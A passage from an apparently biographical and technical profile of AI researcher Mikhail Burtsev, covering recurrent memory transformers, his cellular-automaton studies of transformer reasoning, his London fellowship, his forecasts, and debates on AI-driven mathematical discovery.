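On 131,072 tokens, a one-billion-parameter Llama model with full attention took 8.16 seconds. ARMT cut this to 4.48 seconds, and adding diagonal batching cut it to 2.48. The objection about speed therefore now holds only for short texts. At 4,096 tokens, ordinary Llama was about five times faster than ARMT with batching. Larger models gain less from batching because they already keep the processor busy. For an eight-billion-parameter model, batching cut the ARMT time only from 14.4 to 12.6 seconds.

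The method does not work for the original RMT, whose first layer needs the last layer's output from the previous segment. This dependency lets RMT carry out longer chains of computation, because its memory passes through the full stack of layers once per segment. ARMT gives up some of this computational depth for speed, but *Beyond Memorization* (2025) estimates that its depth still grows with the number of segments, while that of an ordinary transformer or Mamba depends only on the number of layers.

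Sivtsov and colleagues also reported that their one-billion-parameter ARMT, trained on up to 8,192 tokens, correctly answered 94% of two-fact BABILong questions at 32,000 tokens but only 47% at 64,000. Those lengths are far below the 50-million-token record, so the length ARMT can handle evidently depends on the model and its training as well as the design.

### How much can one vector hold?

RMT gained little from extra memory tokens, which could mean that vectors hold little information or that the model writes to them badly. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025), Kuratov, Arkhipov, Burtsev and colleagues directly tested how much a vector can hold. They froze a language model, put one vector in front of a text, and repeatedly adjusted that vector until the model could reproduce the text from it.

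Llama-3.1-8B reproduced 1,568 tokens from a single vector with at least 99% accuracy. It reproduced 792 tokens even when the text was random words, so it was not simply repeating books from its training data. With 16 vectors, a one-billion-parameter Llama reproduced 7,168 tokens. Earlier methods, in which a network compresses a text in a single pass, rarely fit more than ten tokens into each vector without loss.

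So the vectors have plenty of capacity, and the bottleneck is writing information into them. Cramming is not a practical solution because it has to optimise a new vector for every text, which can take thousands of steps. Kuratov and colleagues also left open whether a model can reason with the information in a crammed vector or only reproduce the text.

### Writing by gradient descent

GradMem tries to get some of that capacity in five steps or fewer. RMT writes its memory in one pass and has no way to check the result. Kuratov, Kairov and colleagues (2026), in *GradMem*, again with Burtsev, have the model test its memory against the text and correct it while in use. The update is ordinary gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, but applied only to the memory M:

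M(new) = M(old) − α × gradient of L(M)

L(M) measures how badly the model predicts the text using M, and α sets the step size. The model's weights stay fixed. After the last step, the model loses access to the text and has to answer questions from the memory alone. A few steps are enough because earlier training has prepared both the weights and the starting memory for this kind of correction.

The main test used lists of random key-value pairs and a memory of eight vectors. With 96 pairs, RMT recalled 12.9% of the values, while GradMem recalled 32.6% after one step and 88.4% after five. Letting RMT reread the list did not reliably help. Mamba scored 92.2%, but it had a much larger memory.

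Results on ordinary language were mixed. On short passages from SQuAD, a question-answering test, GradMem scored 54.9% with more steps and 38.1% with fewer, compared with 42.6% for RMT. GradMem and RMT predicted Wikipedia text about equally well, but ARMT beat both, and RMT did better than GradMem on questions that required three facts. GradMem also takes a lot of computation to train, and writing to its memory takes more than a single reading. Kuratov and colleagues suggest using it when many questions concern the same document, so that the memory can be written once and reused.

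### Where the approach stands in 2026

The most realistic test so far is in *Extending LLM Context via Associative Recurrent Memory* (2026), by Kuzmin, Rodkin and colleagues, including Burtsev. They added ARMT to Gemma-3-1B, a small open model from Google, and limited its attention to segments of 1,024 tokens. One task was to predict the types of variables in computer code. After training on inputs of up to 8,000 tokens, ordinary Gemma got 79.7% right within that length, and the ARMT version got 74.9%. On inputs of 32,000 to 65,000 tokens, ordinary Gemma fell to 46.3%, while the ARMT version scored 74.1%.

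Gemma accepts only 32,000 tokens, however, and lost anything beyond that, so its lower score on longer texts is weak evidence about attention itself. Up to 32,000 tokens, Gemma did at least as well as the full ARMT version at every length. A trimmed version, with memory in only five of the 26 layers, did better and reached 80.1% on the longest texts. ARMT has a clearer advantage in efficiency. At 32,000 tokens it used 12 GB of graphics memory in a test where Gemma used about 40 GB, and Kuzmin and colleagues estimate that it needs about 30% less computation. They also found that ARMT clearly outperformed the original RMT, but they added ARMT only to models of up to one billion parameters.

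There is little independent evidence, and some of it comes from robotics. In *RoboMME*, Dai, Fu and colleagues (2026) at the University of Michigan, Stanford and the company Figure AI built 16 simulated tasks in which a robot arm has to remember something, such as how many cubes it has already moved. They compared 14 versions of one robot-control model, which used written notes, stored image features or recurrent states as memory. RMT was one of the two recurrent methods. No design was best on every task. Notes worked best for counting, and stored image features gave the best balance of performance and efficiency. The researchers did not name recurrent memory as the best choice for any type of task.

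RMT also has strong competition from hybrid models such as Jamba and Alibaba's Qwen3.5, which alternate attention layers with recurrent ones. Developers can add ARMT to a model that is already trained, whereas these hybrids must be trained from scratch. The computation in the hybrids' attention layers also still grows quadratically with input length. Even so, large and widely used models have adopted the hybrid design, while no leading model is known to use RMT or ARMT, although the companies behind closed models disclose little about their designs.

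## What has he worked on in London, and what has he said about the future of AI?

Burtsev moved to London in the first year of Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine. In May 2023, Whipple wrote in *The language of maths*, an article for The Times, that Burtsev had been at the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences for six months, which puts his arrival at about November 2022.

### The fellowship

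The London Institute is a small independent research centre with offices in the Royal Institution. It began recruiting theorists affected by the war in May 2022, according to its job notice *Arnold & Landau Fellow*. The institute created ten full-time, three-year posts. Five are Arnold Fellowships, for theorists from Russia, Ukraine and Belarus, and five are Landau Fellowships, for theorists from Russia. The fellowships are named after the Ukrainian-born mathematician Vladimir Arnold and the Russian physicist Lev Landau.

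Thomas Fink, the institute's director, told Whipple that the scheme offered sanctuary but also brought in talented people whom the institute could not otherwise have hired. Burtsev gave his own reasons in the same article: "When everything happened I understood I could not do global science." He added that he had not wanted to participate and described the situation as very depressing. His three-year fellowship should have ended in late 2025, but he was still a fellow in June 2026.

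He also has a smaller post at LSE, whose *Dr Mikhail Burtsev* page lists him as a Visiting Fellow in the Department of Psychological and Behavioural Science, where he contributes to research on how cooperation gives rise to complex organisation. He studied the same subject in his 2006 simulations with Turchin. Another 2024 paper, which he wrote with the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others, is about associative learning, in which an animal learns that one event tends to go with another.

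### Predicting the rows of a cellular automaton

In London, Burtsev has mainly studied whether language models reason or only recall. This is hard to test with ordinary questions, because a model may have seen similar ones in training. He therefore gave transformers a task with too many possible rules to memorise.

A cellular automaton is a row of cells that all change at once according to a fixed rule. In Burtsev's version the row has 20 cells, each 0 or 1. A cell's next value depends on its own value and those of the two neighbours on each side. These five cells can form 2⁵ = 32 patterns, so a rule is a list of 32 outputs, one per pattern. If the rule assigns 1 to the pattern 01101, every cell at the centre of that pattern becomes 1 at the next step. There are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible rules.

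The model is given ten successive rows of 20 cells, but not the rule. The nine updates between them provide 180 examples of the rule, usually enough to reveal most of its 32 outputs, though some patterns may never occur. According to the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences' *Probing AI's limits*, Burtsev trained small transformers on about a million automata and tested them on 100,000 new ones.

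The models predicted the next row with about 96% accuracy. The test rules were new, so the models must have inferred each rule from the rows they were given. When Burtsev had them predict two rows ahead without first generating the row in between, accuracy fell to about 40%. It fell to about 20% for the third and fourth rows, where the models correctly predicted only trivial rows, all 0s or all 1s.

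These lower figures count a row as correct only if all 20 cells are right. Random guessing would succeed about once in a million tries, so 40% is far better than chance. It is still a steep drop, because the model can apply the rule once almost perfectly and predicting the second row only requires applying it twice.

The model might have been unable to infer the rule without seeing the intermediate row, or it might have inferred the rule but been unable to keep track of a row it had not written down. To find out which, Burtsev included the rule in the input. The model then predicted the next row almost perfectly but did about as badly as before on later rows, so inferring the rule was not the main obstacle.

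In another experiment he trained the model to write out the skipped row before giving its answer, and accuracy on the second row rose to about 95%. The written row becomes part of the input, so the model needs to apply the rule only once more. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user asks a chatbot to show its working, uses the same idea.

More layers helped too. A transformer's layers run one after another, and a model that has to work out an intermediate row internally needs some layers for that row and others for the next. The institute's article gives a figure of two or three extra layers per additional row, but the pattern was less regular in later tests. Accuracy on the first two rows stopped improving after four to six layers, the third row kept improving up to about 12, and the fourth remained poor even with 16. Widening the layers, which gives each token a longer vector, made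 little difference.

### Recurrence, memory and extra computation

Those later tests come from *Beyond Memorization*, which first appeared in 2025 and came out in July 2026 in the *Findings of ACL*, a computational linguistics publication. Burtsev wrote it with 11 others, including Rodkin, Kuratov and Bulatov, his co-authors on the memory transformers. They kept the models at four layers and looked for other ways to give them more computation steps.

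One was recurrence. The team compared an ordinary transformer, Mamba, an LSTM (an older type of recurrent network), and ARMT, the version of the Recurrent Memory Transformer with a memory in every layer. Only ARMT learned to predict the second row. The team suspected that reading the rows in segments forced ARMT to store the rule separately from the current row, making the rule easier to reuse.

Another was adaptive computation time, which lets a layer process its own output repeatedly before passing it on. On each pass the layer produces a number between 0 and 1, and it stops once the running total is close to 1 or above it. If the numbers are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4, it stops after the third pass. The result is a weighted average of the three outputs, with weights of 0.3, 0.4 and the remaining 0.3. A penalty during training discourages needless passes.

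The team also tried two kinds of training that let the transformer write out intermediate steps. In reinforcement learning, the model could produce any intermediate text, and its reward depended only on the final row. Chain-of-thought training provided every correct intermediate row.

| Four-layer model | Furthest row it learned to predict |
|---|---|
| Transformer, LSTM or Mamba | next row |
| ARMT | second |
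| Transformer with adaptive computation time | second |
| Transformer with reinforcement learning | third |
| Transformer or ARMT with chain-of-thought training | fourth |

Chain-of-thought training worked best, with the transformer above 90% on all four rows, but it requires correct intermediate steps, which nobody has written out for most real problems. The reinforcement learning result may therefore matter more, since the model needed only the final answers to find a useful way of working.

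The benefit of adaptive computation is less clear. The transformer did about as well on the basic task when the team made every layer run three times, so much of the gain came from extra computation and not from the model's choice of when to stop. Adaptive computation did help when one model had to predict any of the next four rows on request. In that version, ARMT got 43% of second rows right without it and 85% with it, but no model got more than 25% of fourth rows right.

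Burtsev had earlier reported that training a model to predict several future rows, or the rule itself, improved its longer predictions. But in the new experiments, contrary to the team's expectations, training on several future rows helped only when combined with adaptive computation.

A second task supported recurrence more strongly. The models had to compute the running product of a sequence of elements from a mathematical group. The ordinary transformer and Mamba needed more layers as the sequence grew, but ARMT and the LSTM needed only one or two because they passed a state from each step to the next.

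### From toy models to large ones

To test large language models, the team turned a simpler automaton into a story. Seven friends sit around a table, and in each round some of them raise a hand. The model reads what happened in five rounds and predicts the sixth. Of the models tested, only Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the puzzle reliably.

The general argument also applies to large models. Any transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can complete before it produces the next token. Writing out intermediate steps lets it exceed that limit. This helps explain why chatbots answer better when they show their working, and why developers now train them to reason at length before answering.

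The specific limits do not carry over to much larger models. A four-layer model's failure on the third row is little evidence about a system with far more layers and training, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's success shows that a large model could solve the story puzzle by 2025. Burtsev and his co-authors acknowledged that their task was artificial, with fixed rules and nothing hidden or ambiguous, and that they had tested few large models.

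Drawing on this work, Burtsev suggested in the institute's article that smaller models that use their layers more efficiently could make AI cheaper, and might even run advanced reasoning on an ordinary laptop.

### What he expected in 2020

Burtsev's fullest public forecast is in the 2020 interview *Where the world of neural networks is heading*. He said GPT models "have no purpose in life", meaning that they produced human-like text without connecting it to a situation or a goal. He proposed linking them to a knowledge graph such as Wikidata, a database of facts and the relations between them. He also wanted them to understand what a person wants and plan how to help, using reinforcement learning for the planning. He thought better hardware might allow language models, knowledge graphs and reinforcement learning to be combined in five to ten years, which would greatly improve how well machines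 understand people.

He was right early on about reinforcement learning. OpenAI used it in 2022 to make a GPT model follow instructions, and in 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described using it to train its R1 model to reason. He was also right that language models still had plenty of room to improve. But he had thought that reinforcement learning itself was starting to stall, and it instead became a standard part of training language models.

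Knowledge graphs turned out to matter much less. Leading models learn most of their facts from text and look up others by searching documents or calling other programs. He was right that models need to draw on reliable outside information, but developers did not adopt the source he preferred. He also hoped that evolutionary methods would find better network designs, though he warned that there were too many possible designs for quick results. The main language models still use the transformer, which people designed.

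A year later Burtsev co-wrote a 232-page Russian book, *Strong Artificial Intelligence: On the Approaches to Superintelligence*. "Strong" AI here means artificial general intelligence. Smolin and Shen cite the book in *How and why to overcome the barriers between us and AGI* for the claim that such AI has gone from science fiction to a practical goal since about 2017. Because the book has several authors, it is a poor guide to what Burtsev himself expected.

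### Can AI make discoveries?

His public statements in London have mostly been about mathematics, and he has made them jointly with others. In January 2024 he and Yang-Hui He, a mathematical physicist at the institute, published a letter in *Nature*, "Can AI make genuine theoretical discoveries?" In later writings, Yang-Hui He traces the Birch Test to this letter. The test is named after Bryan Birch, who helped to find a famous conjecture about elliptic curves through computer experiments in the 1960s.

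According to He (2025) in *Mathematics*, an AI discovery must meet three conditions. It must be automatic, with no person choosing the data, literature or algorithm; interpretable, so that a human expert can understand the statement; and non-trivial, so that other mathematicians think it worth working on.

In early 2026, Yang-Hui He thought nothing had passed the Birch Test. His slides *AI-assisted Theoretical Discovery* list the nearest misses. One is the discovery of "murmurations", wave-like patterns in data about elliptic curves that he and his colleagues noticed with the help of AI. It fails because people guided the search. Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, solved two problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős with no human intervention. But the test also requires the machine to find a question worth asking, and Aristotle did not come up with a conjecture of its own.

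Burtsev and He returned to the subject in June 2026 in a *Nature* comment with Evgeny Sobko, Ananyo Bhattacharya and Thore Graepel, a researcher at Google DeepMind. *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics* (Burtsev, He and colleagues, 2026) divides research into four overlapping phases: choosing the questions, stating ideas precisely, proposing conjectures, and solving problems and checking the results.

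They thought AI was strongest at the last of these, especially checking proofs, and weakest at choosing questions, because it lacked "taste", a sense of where a question comes from and why it matters now. AI could propose many conjectures, but most were trivial, already known or false, and experts had to pick out the good ones. The five authors expected progress to come from groups of specialised agents, some generating ideas and others trying to refute them, rather than from one all-purpose AI mathematician.

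Their main conclusion was that the deepest advances often need radically new concepts, which no AI system had yet invented. "For now, the decisive creative leaps are still made by humans," they wrote. They also judged the state of the art still limited overall, despite signs that progress was speeding up.

That last judgement was soon out of date. In August OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, including one that the mathematician Timothy Gowers had not necessarily expected to see solved in his lifetime. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) called the results extraordinarily impressive but did not think that AI was better than people at every part of mathematics. He noted that nearly all the famous results so far were counterexamples, which disprove a general claim by giving a case where it fails.

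Even larger results came in the autumn. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. About 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, 2026). In October AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a basic assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November. It breaks the pattern Gowers had noticed, because it proves a general claim instead of disproving one.

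AI can now solve problems that had defeated mathematicians for generations, and machines have produced at least some of the decisive ideas. Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that one of its models found the central algorithm for its own refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis with no human input. This is hard to reconcile with Burtsev and his co-authors' statement that people still make the decisive leaps, unless "leap" means something more than the idea that solves the problem.

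The Navier–Stokes case is less clear. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

The claim about new concepts has held up better. A solution can be brilliant without introducing a concept that reorganises a field. Richard Feynman's path integral, which describes a quantum system by combining all the ways in which something could happen, is arguably such a concept, and physicists and mathematicians have built on it for decades. It may take years to learn whether any idea in the AI proofs will lead to as much further work. People had posed all three of the autumn's problems, two of them more than a century ago in some form, so by the standard He applied to the Erdős problems, the autumn proofs would also fall short of the Birch Test.

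### AI risk

Burtsev's published remarks on the dangers of AI are brief and appear in co-written papers. The checklist in the 2022 Recurrent Memory Transformer paper states that the method has no specific societal impacts. In *Beyond Memorization*, he and his co-authors noted that better reasoning might have "dual-use risks", meaning people could use it for harm as well as good, but thought their findings mainly exposed limits. The programme notes for an undated Russian podcast with him, *Таймкоды и материалы к подкасту “Тренды в AI, NLP и проект DeepPavlop”*, list a segment on the ethical problems of large models. He appears to have written little else about AI risk or alignment.
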